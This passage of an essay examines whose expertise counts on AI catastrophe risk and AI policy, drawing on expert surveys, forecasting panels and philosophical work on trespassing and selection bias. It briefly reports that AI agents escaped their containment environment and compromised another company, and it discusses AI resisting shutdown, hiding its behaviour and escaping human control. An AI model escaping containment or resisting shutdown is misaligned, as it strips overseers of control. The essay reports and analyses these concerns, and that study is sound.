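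Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security was surprised by how much they agreed that the risk is real. She said at the launch event that she hears less agreement from people who build biological AI models or have worked in laboratories. If she is right, the estimate for the biological links depends on whether the editor consults a security specialist or a biologist. Security specialists may know more about what hostile groups have tried, or their jobs may require them to assume the worst.

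### What economists were asked

Economists study how companies behave when a rival is about to overtake them, how fast new technology spreads, and how much safeguards cost. These questions are relevant to almost every way AI could cause a catastrophe, because a company that fears losing the race has a reason to skip tests.

Some economists have made forecasts about catastrophe as members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the panel's ninth survey, from May and June 2026, gives one median for all the experts and no separate figure for economists. That median also reflects the forecasts of computer scientists, company staff and policy researchers, so it would be inaccurate to quote it as the view of "leading economists".

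Members answered twice, once assuming that AI progresses slowly until 2030 and remains a capable assistant, and once assuming that it progresses fast enough to match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

| AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

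A single assumption about the pace of AI development multiplies the estimated risk this century by five. Investment, wages and the supply of chips all affect that pace, so economists can help estimate the risk even if they know nothing about viruses or neural networks.

The 10% is also lower than the 12% that AI experts gave for the same death toll in the 2022 tournament, even though only the new panel was asked to assume rapid progress. This fits the suspicion that a tournament about existential risk attracts people who worry about it. But the new panel covers more fields and answered four years later, so recruitment may not be the only reason for the difference.

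The panel also forecast smaller harms, for which economists are better prepared. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The FBI put American cybercrime losses in 2025 at nearly $21 billion. The experts' median forecast for 2031 was $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. An economist who expects losses on this scale may seem to agree with the AI-risk specialists, since Saeri and colleagues counted very large financial losses as catastrophes.

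### What philosophers add

Philosophers can check whether the links in the argument are clearly defined and whether the conclusion follows from them, though they have no special knowledge of how likely any link is. The leaders at the 2026 summit needed this help when they disagreed about whether a future without humans could still avoid "disempowerment".

Few survey results are worth quoting here. Participants in Müller's 2011 conference gave existential catastrophe a mean probability of 18%, but they included other AI theorists as well as philosophers, and the figure reflects who attends such a conference more than what philosophers in general believe.

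Müller and Bostrom disagree about the case for extinction risk from AI. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine could pursue a worthless goal at humanity's expense. In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021), Müller and Michael Cannon replied that the standard argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that machines will become superintelligent and escape human control needs *general* intelligence, the kind people have, which includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. The orthogonality thesis needs *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end. If the two premises use different senses of the word, they don't together support the conclusion.

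A defender of Bostrom can answer that instrumental intelligence is dangerous enough. A machine that plans and persuades far better than people do could defeat them whether or not it questions its goals. If it does question its goals, it might decide to keep them, as people often do. Müller and Cannon's argument therefore weakens the case for one route to catastrophe more than the case that catastrophe is possible, and they accept that badly designed or misused AI could do great harm. Someone they persuaded might lower their estimate of the probability of a takeover by superintelligent AI without changing their estimate for an engineered pandemic.

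### Judging outside one's field

One reason to ask each specialist for one link is that clever people often go wrong outside their own subject. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2019) says an expert is trespassing when they pass judgement in another field without the necessary competence. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and then told the public that large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer.

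Many questions are what Ballantyne and Dunning, in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf*, call "hybridized", meaning that answering them takes evidence and methods from at least two disciplines. The AI-assisted pandemic is an extreme case, because each person in the table of links is an expert on only one of its five rows. A machine-learning professor who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and a virologist who puts it at 20% are both trespassing on other experts' fields.

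Ballantyne and Dunning think a person who notices this often has reason either to learn the other fields or to stop giving confident answers. *On “Epistemic Trespassing” and Intellectual Modesty* points out that Ballantyne also allows that people can answer a hybridized question responsibly by drawing on several fields, for example by working together.

The Noahpinion blog post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* objects that somebody has to assign each question to a field, and that Ballantyne doesn't say who. Collins and Evans's theory has the same gap. AI-risk specialists could claim that the whole chain belongs to their field, and machine-learning researchers could reply that no such field exists. The post also argues that Ballantyne overlooks the benefits of trespassing.

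The laboratory trial is a small example of such a benefit. The superforecasters were trespassing when they predicted how beginners would do, yet their predictions were closer than the virologists'. They may have been better at using what others knew, since ignorance of virology can hardly have helped them. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that people who venture outside their field need relevant skills and evidence, but also a good sense of how and to whom to defer, which includes taking other people's opinions and the state of the debate very seriously.

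### Is anyone an expert on the whole chain?

A panel drawn from many fields can still ask its members to judge things outside their expertise. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes its Delphi panel as covering every area of AI risk, but even on weapons and mass harm, each panellist rated the final outcome rather than the step leading to it that they knew best. A weapons specialist had to guess how well AI safeguards would work, and an AI specialist had to guess how well public-health agencies would respond. Averaging their ratings mixes knowledge of one step with guesses about the others.

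The alternative is to ask each group only for the probability of its own link in the chain and multiply the answers, but then somebody has to choose the links. That person must also make sure that each answer assumes the earlier links hold, and notice paths to catastrophe that nobody has listed. AI-risk specialists have had more practice at this than most people. Reactor-safety engineers did similar work when they traced routes to a meltdown, and generalist forecasters do it whenever they break a question into parts. Neither the AI-risk specialists nor the forecasters have a record of getting such a chain right, because no AI catastrophe has happened.

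The job requires what Collins and Evans called interactional expertise, in five or six fields. Such a person would still be making judgments outside their own expertise, but others could check those judgments. A virologist who can't judge a bare claim that the risk is 0.2% can still dispute the 10% in the third row of the table.

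## Who counts as an expert on AI policy

Even if every specialist agreed that the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic was 0.2%, they could still disagree about whether governments should slow the development of frontier models, the most capable AI systems. One might think that nobody could enforce a slowdown, and another that faster medical progress is worth the risk. The policy question is partly about AI, partly about how rules work, and partly about whose interests matter and how much. Someone who knows a great deal about one part may know no more than a layperson about the others.

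Campaigners often treat the parts as one. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) introduces its warning about AI that can build itself with the words "Experts agree". Eight days earlier, Conitzer's *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) had argued that there are not even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes. Even if experts did agree about the danger, that would not be enough to condemn Anthropic, because it also matters what its rivals would do if it stopped. This is why Conitzer uses game theory to analyse the choice of a developer whose competitor faces the same decision.

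### Approval before release

One possible AI policy is a rule that companies must get a government agency's approval before they release a frontier model. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that President Trump signed an executive order setting up a related but voluntary framework for evaluation and early access. Under a compulsory rule, the agency could refuse to approve a release. Judging that rule requires answers to at least six questions.

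| Question | What it is about | Who knows most about it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can tests reveal a model's dangerous abilities before release? | AI | Evaluators and machine-learning researchers |
| How much harm can a model do while only its developer is using it? | AI | Company staff, evaluators and computer-security specialists |
| Can an agency hire enough good testers and decide quickly? | Rules | Regulators and people who study regulation |
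| Would companies obey, move abroad or find a way round the rule? | Rules | Economists and lawyers |
| Would rival countries slow down too, and could anyone check? | Rules | Diplomats, arms inspectors and specialists in AI chips |
| How much delay is a given cut in the risk worth, and to whom? | Values | Disputed |

An unfavourable answer to any of the first five questions could be enough to defeat the proposal. For example, a rule that applies only at release does nothing about harm that starts inside the company. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and compromised Hugging Face, after which OpenAI paused some of its frontier development. People who test such agents are well placed to estimate how often this might happen, but they have no special knowledge of whether an agency could hire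 enough staff. An official who has spent twenty years approving new medicines knows much more about staffing an agency but may know nothing about language models.

The question about rival countries may be the hardest of the factual ones. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that no AI company can slow the others, so one that pauses alone might lose years of work without making the world any safer. *The Closing Window* (2026) similarly argues that a country that holds back risks falling behind, so almost any lasting restraint requires countries to be able to check on each other. It also argues that governments would need largely the same machinery to slow or steer AI as to halt it, including ways to monitor how people use AI chips.

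Such checks have a precedent. *Who Can Say No?* describes how the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. People who negotiated or carried out those inspections know things about verification that nobody would learn at a machine-learning conference. They would still need help from chip specialists, because a computer looks the same from outside when it starts training a more dangerous model.

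The Trump administration says America can't pause AI development because China won't, according to Axios. Whether China would pause is a question about a foreign government, so specialists on China should carry more weight on it than AI researchers or Treasury officials. Connor Martin, who used to help run the American committee that screens foreign investment for security risks, also doubts that a slowdown will happen. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* gives his reason as the companies' competing incentives. He may well be right, but his forecast doesn't settle whether the companies should slow down.

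Even people who agree about the danger can disagree about a particular law. When two members of Congress published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, Transformer judged it the best and most serious AI safety bill so far, but found the AI safety community divided over whether it was good enough. Whether it is good enough depends partly on whether a better bill could pass, and experienced legislative staff are better judges of that than safety researchers.

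### Whose interests matter

Now suppose two American officials agree on all the facts. They think the approval rule would cut the chance of a disaster that kills a million people from 2% to 1%, but would also delay new treatments that would have saved 5,000 Americans. (These numbers are invented.) On average, the lower risk would save 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 lives. If the victims were spread evenly around the world, about 400 of those lives, or 4%, would be American.

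An official who counts every life equally supports the rule because 10,000 is more than 5,000, while one who thinks an American agency should count only American lives opposes it because 400 is less than 5,000. Years of studying AI together might not settle their disagreement.

The philosopher Peter Singer thinks that some people are better than others at such questions. In his short article *Moral Experts* (1972), he argued that someone who understands moral concepts and arguments, and has time to gather the facts and think them over, should reach sound conclusions more often than someone without these advantages. A philosopher might ask the second official whether a Chinese agency would be right to ignore American deaths. An official who says no would have to explain how that answer fits with their own view.

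David Archard, another philosopher, denied in *Why Moral Philosophers Are Not and Should Not Be Moral Experts* (2011) that other people have reason to defer to philosophers. He argued that philosophers ultimately base their theories on common-sense morality, which ordinary people already have a good command of. He thought the more familiar argument, that philosophers disagree with one another, was weak. He added that even if philosophers had some limited expertise, autonomy and democracy would give them reason not to want deference. David Estlund made a similar point more bluntly in *Democratic Authority* (2008), writing, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

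Singer's case is strongest where the problem is inconsistency. Philosophers are trained to notice when someone's view about foreigners conflicts with their other views. But the official can remove the conflict by changing either view, and training in philosophy doesn't obviously help anyone choose which. That training therefore seems a good reason to ask philosophers for their arguments, but not to count their votes. A poll that found 60% of ethicists in favour of approval before release would also be hard to interpret, because their answers would depend on guesses about testing, enforcement and China.

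Polls of other experts have the same problem. In the national security survey, the Institute for Security and Technology found that 61% of respondents put the probability of an AI catastrophe at or above their own threshold for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. Yet 60% had put the chance of a catastrophe with 10 million deaths below 5%. If both questions meant the same catastrophe and everyone answered both, at least 21% of respondents (61 + 60 − 100) had a threshold below 5%. A career in national security may help someone estimate the risk, but it is less clear why it should give them special authority over how much risk other people ought to bear for American leadership.

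### What researchers and company staff want

AI researchers seem to lean towards caution about pace, but the surveys asked about different things. In a 2024 University College London survey, four in ten researchers said that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible and 29% said it should, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*. The four in ten could include researchers who are happy with the current pace, so the result doesn't show how many wanted a slowdown.

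A more recent survey addresses policy more directly. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on 7 November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. "Slowing or stopping" is a different position from "not as quickly as possible", so this result does not show a rise from 40%. The size of the majority is also hard to interpret without knowing who the researchers were and how the survey reached them.

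The phrase "slowing or stopping" combines two policies as well. The headline figure would be 53% whether 50% wanted to slow development and 3% wanted to stop it, or 20% wanted to slow it and 33% wanted to stop it. A government that read the second result as support for a modest approval rule would misunderstand a third of the researchers. The distinction matters to the public too. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

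Company employees made a more precise request in July 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures, asks the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the chief executive of Anthropic. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, all of whom worked at companies building frontier models.

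The statement's signatories ask for the means to slow down AI, and say only that the world "may need" to use them. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools are for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. A signatory could therefore oppose slowing AI today. The comments that some signatories added show how much their views differ. Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. Christian Ryan of Anthropic values an American-backed effort partly because he thinks the liberties of the free world depend on it.

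The 1,171 signatures also can't show what share of company researchers agree, because a petition records only the people who sign. Nobody knows how many people at the companies saw the statement and decided against signing. Dividing by total staff wouldn't give that share either, because Google alone has well over 100,000 employees, most of whom don't build frontier models.

The signatures are better evidence on some parts of the question than on others. The statement says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and people who run that research are very well placed to know what the companies believe. They also know firsthand how much pressure they are under to keep up with competitors. But their claim that the world lacks the tools to control the pace is partly about treaties and inspections, where most of them are outsiders.

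### The public and the experts

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, compared experts with the public in an April 2025 report. For its expert sample, Pew surveyed 1,013 people living in the United States who had been authors or presenters at one or more of 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. The conferences covered ethics, business and policy as well as technical research, so the sample covered more subjects than AI Impacts' did. It excluded everyone abroad, and company staff who don't speak or publish at conferences.

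The experts were far more optimistic than the public, with 56% expecting AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults. But the two groups had almost the same views on regulation, so the experts' optimism would probably have been a poor guide to their policy views. When Pew asked whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough, 56% of experts and 58% of the public chose "not far enough".

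About 60% of the experts at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Company staff may know about precautions that academics can't see, or they may think better of their employers.

The University College London survey found a similar difference when it asked whether companies should be free to train AI models on any publicly available data, a question with little room for inside knowledge. Tech Brew reports that 25% of researchers in industry agreed, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics were closer to the public's view, and were even more likely to say that companies should need explicit permission from whoever created the material. The gap is small, but it matters when someone reports what "AI researchers" want, because most of the survey's respondents worked outside industry and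 its overall result would mostly reflect the stricter group.

The rule also affects the two groups differently. A company that trains models saves money if it doesn't need permission, while a professor may have written books and papers the company wants to use. Both understand how training works, so more technical knowledge wouldn't obviously lead them to agree. Novelists and photographers know less about training but have at least as much at stake.

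If Archard is right about values, the public's priorities should matter for the last question in the table. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64% of American adults think AI is developing too fast, 27% think the pace is about right and 8% think it is too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. That comparison is probably more useful to a legislator than the 64%, because it shows people's priorities, whereas the answer "too fast" also depends on what they believe AI can do.

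### Specialists in governance

People who study government and international relations ought to be the experts on how rules work. The Council on Foreign Relations asked 350 foreign-policy experts what they expected by 2035 (*CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*). More than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented, and only 5% expected domestic institutions such as courts and regulators to keep up with AI. These predictions could lead one reader to want a much stronger regulator and another to decide that an approval rule is bound to fail.

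A survey of what specialists want governments to do might not produce a clear answer. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes asking AI experts in the United States and China which risks they see and which ways of dealing with them look most promising. It predicts that for now the answers would contradict each other and no clear majority would emerge, but it expects beliefs to converge as the risks become more apparent.

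Someone would also have to decide who belongs in such a survey. For the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, Murphy and colleagues looked for prominent experts "whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult", including influential policy specialists from nonprofits. This criterion is useful for learning what officials are likely to hear. It is a weaker guide to who is right, because officials may consult people for being well known, well connected or agreeable, and might overlook a specialist whose unpopular warnings proved correct.

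Germany's Science Media Center, which supplies journalists with comments from scientists, instead published the opinions of nine researchers in September 2026, in *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?* ("Is slower AI research necessary?"; Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues, 2026). Most work on AI, but two are law professors, Silja Vöneky and Matthias Kettemann, and one is a virologist, Simon Wain-Hobson. They favoured regulation and evaluation, and described the risks as real but hard to measure. Nine people chosen by an editor can't represent their professions, but a journalist who read their comments could ask a lawyer about the law and a virologist about viruses. That is harder for a journalist who has only a single percentage from 4,000 computer scientists.

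### How official bodies choose experts

Governments have had to write down who qualifies as an expert. The European Union's AI Act creates a scientific panel to help the European Commission enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up a scientific panel to assess the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The International AI Safety Report, which came out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England, summarises research on what advanced AI can do and how it could cause harm. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun.

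| | EU scientific panel | UN scientific panel | International AI Safety Report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses | The European Commission | The Secretary-General recommends members and the General Assembly appoints them | The chair assembles the writers, and governments nominate advisers |
| Size | Up to 60 | 40 | About 100 |
| Expertise | Scientific or technical expertise in AI | Outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, across disciplines | Left to the chair and the governments |
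| Ties to AI companies | Members must be independent of every AI provider | Members must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share an employer | Company staff can comment on drafts |
| Nationality | Fair geographical balance | No more than two members from any country | About 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominate an adviser |

The EU and the UN differ most in how they treat company staff. The EU's independence rule would exclude everyone who signed *Pacing the Frontier* as an employee, including people who know more about unreleased models than any professor does. The UN would accept them if they disclosed their interests. The EU's rule is easier to defend for a panel that helps enforce the law. Its members can formally alert the Commission's AI Office to a dangerous model, so a company employee on the panel could face a choice between reporting their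 employer and reporting a rival.

The UN's nationality rule gives the United States and China at most four of the 40 seats between them, although their companies build most of the leading models. A panel of the 40 most-cited AI researchers would look very different. But AI will affect people in every country, and a Kenyan health official may know better than a Californian engineer how a badly tested medical chatbot would harm people in Nairobi. The panel loses some technical depth under the rule but gains wider knowledge of AI's consequences, and probably legitimacy.

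The safety report relies most heavily on Bengio's judgement. He has warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction, and a sceptic could reasonably worry that the writers he brings together will share his concern. Advisers nominated by governments comment on the drafts, and they provide a check because their governments disagree about how seriously to take the risk. However, the writers have the final say over the text.

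None of these bodies claims authority over values. The safety report doesn't recommend policies, the General Assembly told its panel to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the EU's panel advises officials who make the decisions. In practice, technical advice is hard to separate from value judgments. Someone has to decide whether a report gives more pages to extinction or to lost jobs, and technical expertise can't settle which matters more to the reader.

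The separation didn't prevent a dispute over the UN panel. When the General Assembly voted on the 40 members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate's main complaint was that the UN was overreaching by involving itself in AI governance at all, an objection that would have applied whatever the members' credentials.

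## Whether studying the risk informs people or attracts the worried

AI-risk specialists give much higher estimates of the chance of extinction than most machine-learning researchers do. The specialists may have learned things in years of study that other researchers don't know, and if so their opinions deserve extra weight. Or people who already fear AI may be more likely to specialise in its risks, in which case the high estimates mostly reflect who enters the field.

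A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Imagine 1,000 new machine-learning graduates, of whom 100 put the chance of extinction at 30% and 900 put it at 3%. Half of the worried graduates and 2% of the others take jobs in AI safety. That makes 68 specialists, 50 of them worried. The specialists' median is 30% and everyone else's is 3%, although nobody has learned anything. Now imagine instead that 68 graduates join the field at random, and what they learn there persuades enough of them that 50 now put the chance at 30%. The two medians are the same as before.

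Whether study persuades people or attracts those already worried matters because, as Goldman argued about followers, agreement is no evidence if people would have agreed anyway. Graduates who put the risk at 30% when they arrived, and would have kept that estimate whatever they read, provide no evidence beyond their original opinion. But if the research persuaded them, their change of mind gives an outsider some evidence, because they might have stayed at 3% had the research been reassuring.

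Many specialists probably don't fit neatly into either explanation. Someone who reads a book about AI at 19 and then looks for work in the field may have been worried before joining, but only because they found the book's argument convincing. Their estimate deserves at least as much weight as a well-read student's, and whether it deserves more depends on what they learned afterwards.

### What the worried know

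Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that the least concerned were the least familiar with AI safety ideas such as instrumental convergence. This is the idea that AI systems with goals as different as proving theorems and selling shoes would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal.

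Only 21% of the experts knew this concept well or fairly well. (The abstract describes the 21% as everyone who "had heard of" it, but in the detailed results 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves 16% who knew a little.) Of that 21%, 29% thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the rest. The gap was wider for scalable oversight, which means ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Only 15% of the experts familiar with it agreed that people can always turn off an AI system that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

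Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing this research than from disagreeing with it. But people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it and learn its vocabulary, so their worry may explain their knowledge rather than the other way round. The most concerned experts also knew slightly less about machine learning, so a sceptic could argue that they worry because they don't know enough about how AI systems work.

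The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated" was 0.23, so each accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. A few safety researchers may have produced much of that correlation. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. All the averages for safety researchers are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that there were only seven of them. Most came from a Cambridge fellowship that trains people in AI safety and also funded the survey, so they may have been worried about the risks before they learned terms like "instrumental convergence".

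Field also ran a small experiment, which is a better way to separate cause from effect. Participants rated nine statements about AI, read one of four short texts chosen at random, and rated the statements again. In one text, Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, explained the danger. Another was a news article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions hardly changed, whichever text people read. If experts were unconcerned mainly because they hadn't encountered the arguments, Russell's explanation should have had more effect. However, the reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people reached this part of the study, or about 22 for each text. The experiment makes a large, immediate effect unlikely, but it can't show the effect of a year of study.

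Larger surveys also suggest that thinking about the subject doesn't by itself raise estimates much. In 2023, AI Impacts found a median of 5% both in its whole sample and among researchers who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. ("A little" meant, for example, that the subject had come up in conversation a few times.) Those who had thought about it a lot or a great deal gave similar or somewhat higher estimates. This difference is much smaller than the gap between 5% and the 25% median among safety leaders in 2026.

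This comparison could miss the researchers whose views changed most when they thought about the risk, since some of them may have left to work on AI safety and stopped publishing at general conferences. Researchers who have barely considered the subject may also answer 5% just to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project thought about the risk for much longer, and their estimates hardly changed. They could state the other side's arguments well, so ignorance doesn't explain their low estimates. But they were chosen for their scepticism, so they may be unusually hard to persuade.

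### A book talk at Harvard

People sometimes become more worried when they hear the case for worrying. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Kestin and Soares report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that 89 people answered the same questions before and after the event, which lasted about an hour.

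The audience was already very worried when it arrived, because a talk with that title attracts people who take the risk seriously. The median attendee put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at around 50%, ten times the median among machine-learning researchers in 2023. The wording may explain part of the difference, because attendees had to assume that companies would develop AI largely without outside interference. But before the talk, 93% of attendees agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates asked about the same sentence in 2024.

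Attendees who had read or heard little about the subject also started with estimates about as high as those of people who knew it well, so knowledge didn't explain which attendees were worried at the start.

By the end, the median estimate had risen to around 70%. The less people knew about the subject beforehand, the more likely they were to raise their estimates. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Ten people are too few to show that expertise makes anyone resistant to persuasion. But if most of the persuasion happens in the first few hours, a specialist's estimate may mostly reflect the introductory arguments rather than the years of research that followed.

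The newcomers' change of mind is also weak evidence that the arguments are right. They had just spent an hour with one of the most committed advocates of a single view, and may have felt some pressure to agree even though the poll was anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first questionnaire, and some of them may have left because they were unconvinced. Soares, who gave the talk, co-authored the study.

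### Climate science and philosophy of religion

Specialists also differ from their colleagues about climate change and about God, but probably for opposite reasons.

Earth scientists who know more about the climate are more likely to attribute global warming to people. Skeptical Science's *It's settled* breaks down a 2009 survey by profession: 47% of economic geologists, 64% of meteorologists, 82% of all Earth scientists and 97% of publishing climate scientists accepted that people were responsible. *Consensus on consensus* (2016) found similar agreement, 90% to 100%, among publishing climate scientists across six studies.

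For *Consensus revisited* (2021), Myers, Doran and colleagues surveyed Earth scientists again, ten years after the first survey. Of 153 people whose climate expertise they had independently confirmed, 98.7% agreed that human activity was causing most of the warming. So did all those who had published at least 20 papers on climate change between 2015 and 2019. Other Earth scientists had moved closer to the specialists' view. IOP Publishing, which published the study, says that 91% of all respondents agreed, about 11 percentage points more than in 2009. Agreement among meteorologists rose from 64% to 91%.

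Philosophers of religion are far more likely than other philosophers to believe in God. *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz, 2018) lists three earlier surveys in which 60% to 73% of philosophers of religion were theists, compared with 12% to 24% of other philosophers. A believer could say that the specialists know the arguments best. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* takes roughly this position, and argues that if any philosophers are experts on God, philosophers of religion are.

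De Cruz's own survey suggests that most of the theists already believed in God when they entered the field. She asked 139 philosophers of religion why they had chosen the subject, and 36% cited their religious identity or experience, the most common reason. Seventeen had lost their belief in God or another religious belief, often as undergraduates, while 13 had gone from atheism or agnosticism to belief. Only 11 of the 85 current theists had once been atheists or agnostics. If studying the arguments explained why so many are theists, we would expect more of them to have converted.

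These are people's own accounts of their past, and De Cruz found her respondents through a mailing list and philosophy blogs. She also couldn't reach anyone who had lost their faith and then left the field. Such people would strengthen the case for selection, since they would be more examples of study reducing belief.

| | Climate science | Philosophy of religion | AI risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
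| Question | Are people causing most of the warming? | Does God exist? | How likely is extinction or permanent disempowerment? |
| Specialists | 98.7% say yes | 60–73% say yes | Median of 25%, with answers from 5% to 95% |
| Others in the wider field | 91% say yes, including the specialists | 12–24% say yes | Median of 5% |
| Have the others moved towards the specialists? | Yes, between 2009 and 2019 | Not clearly | Not by 2023: the median was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023 |
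| Can observations correct the specialists? | Yes | Hardly | On some steps of the argument, but not on the final number |

On the overall chance of extinction, AI risk looks more like philosophy of religion than climate science. The specialists disagree enormously among themselves, their colleagues hadn't moved towards their views by 2023, and no measurement could show that an estimate of 25% is too high. The comparison is a little unfair, because the climate scientists were judging something that had already happened, and they would surely agree less about the chance that warming will end civilisation.

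But parts of the case for worrying are more like climate science. Evaluators can test whether an AI system resists being switched off or hides what it is doing, and a sceptical machine-learning researcher can repeat the test. If specialists expect such behaviour before other researchers do, and the tests then find it, that is a good reason to think the specialists learned something from studying the risk. An editor can therefore give their views extra weight on such questions without giving the same weight to their estimates of how likely extinction is.

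Selection also affects machine-learning researchers. A student who thinks AI will probably kill everyone is less likely to spend a career making it more capable, and Kestin and Soares mention career choice as one thing that might lower AI researchers' estimates. The researchers' 5% median is therefore not a neutral baseline for judging the specialists' estimates. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* similarly attributes the atheism of philosophers in general partly to who enters and stays in the profession.

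A belief can have a suspicious origin and still be true. De Cruz recalls the philosopher G. A. Cohen's observation that most Oxford graduate students of his generation accepted a certain distinction between kinds of truth, while most Harvard students rejected it. A student who discovers this has a reason to check the arguments again, since where somebody studied has no bearing on who is right. The same goes for a safety researcher who was convinced before starting, and for a professor who learned in graduate school to find the subject silly. But checking again may not be enough. De Cruz cites studies in which theist and atheist philosophers each rated the arguments for their own view of God's existence more highly.

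### Pay, donations and careers

It can also be unclear whether people's views on AI came before their financial interests or after. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy has a good reason to join an AI company and accept shares in it, and owning the shares is then a reason to keep expecting it. Someone who fears AI may likewise join a nonprofit whose donors share that fear, and may later find it awkward to tell the donors that the danger is small.

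Owning shares in an AI company could push a person's opinion about danger in either direction. The shares gain value if investors think AI is very powerful, and frightening predictions may encourage that belief. But they lose value if governments respond by slowing development. The companies whose AI assistants summarise expert opinion have the same mixed interest.

Working in industry doesn't seem to change people's views much. In Field's survey, people in industry were slightly more inclined than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, by 0.3 on the five-point scale. But only about 14 people from industry answered, so the difference could easily be chance. AI Impacts found medians of at least 5% among both industry and academic authors in 2023. We can't infer much from either result about staff at the few companies building the most advanced models, who have far more money at stake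 than an engineer at an ordinary software firm.

Donors and organisations that take the risk seriously pay for much of the research on what experts think of it. A Cambridge fellowship funded Field, Open Philanthropy paid for the 2023 project with sceptics, and the Future of Life Institute paid for the national security survey. Such funding can influence which questions researchers ask and whom they invite, but it doesn't always produce the answer a donor might want. The sceptics in the Open Philanthropy project, for example, kept their low estimates.

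Careers may matter more than donations. If a specialist decides that the risk is negligible, much of their experience loses its value, and they may have to look for another job. A professor who decides that the risk is 30% has to ask whether their life's work has been a mistake. Either might avoid looking closely at the other side's case without being dishonest.

Opinions are therefore more informative when people lose something by holding them. Jacob Coxon's warning carries some extra weight because he lost Anthropic shares by resigning when he did, though he may have had other reasons to leave. A safety researcher who publicly gave up on the field after concluding that the risk was tiny would deserve similar attention. Most respondents to the 2020 survey of specialists had become less worried about a single hostile AI, which is mild evidence that specialists can accept reassuring arguments.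 But they lost little by changing their minds, because they could keep their jobs and worry about a different scenario.

### Knowing a technology from the inside

People who work closely with a technology may be less certain about it than people a little further away. In his 1990 history of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a "certainty trough". Engineers who produced the evidence about missile accuracy knew where that evidence was weak, and opponents of the missiles distrusted it. The most confident people were in between, such as officials who supported the programme but hadn't done the measurements.

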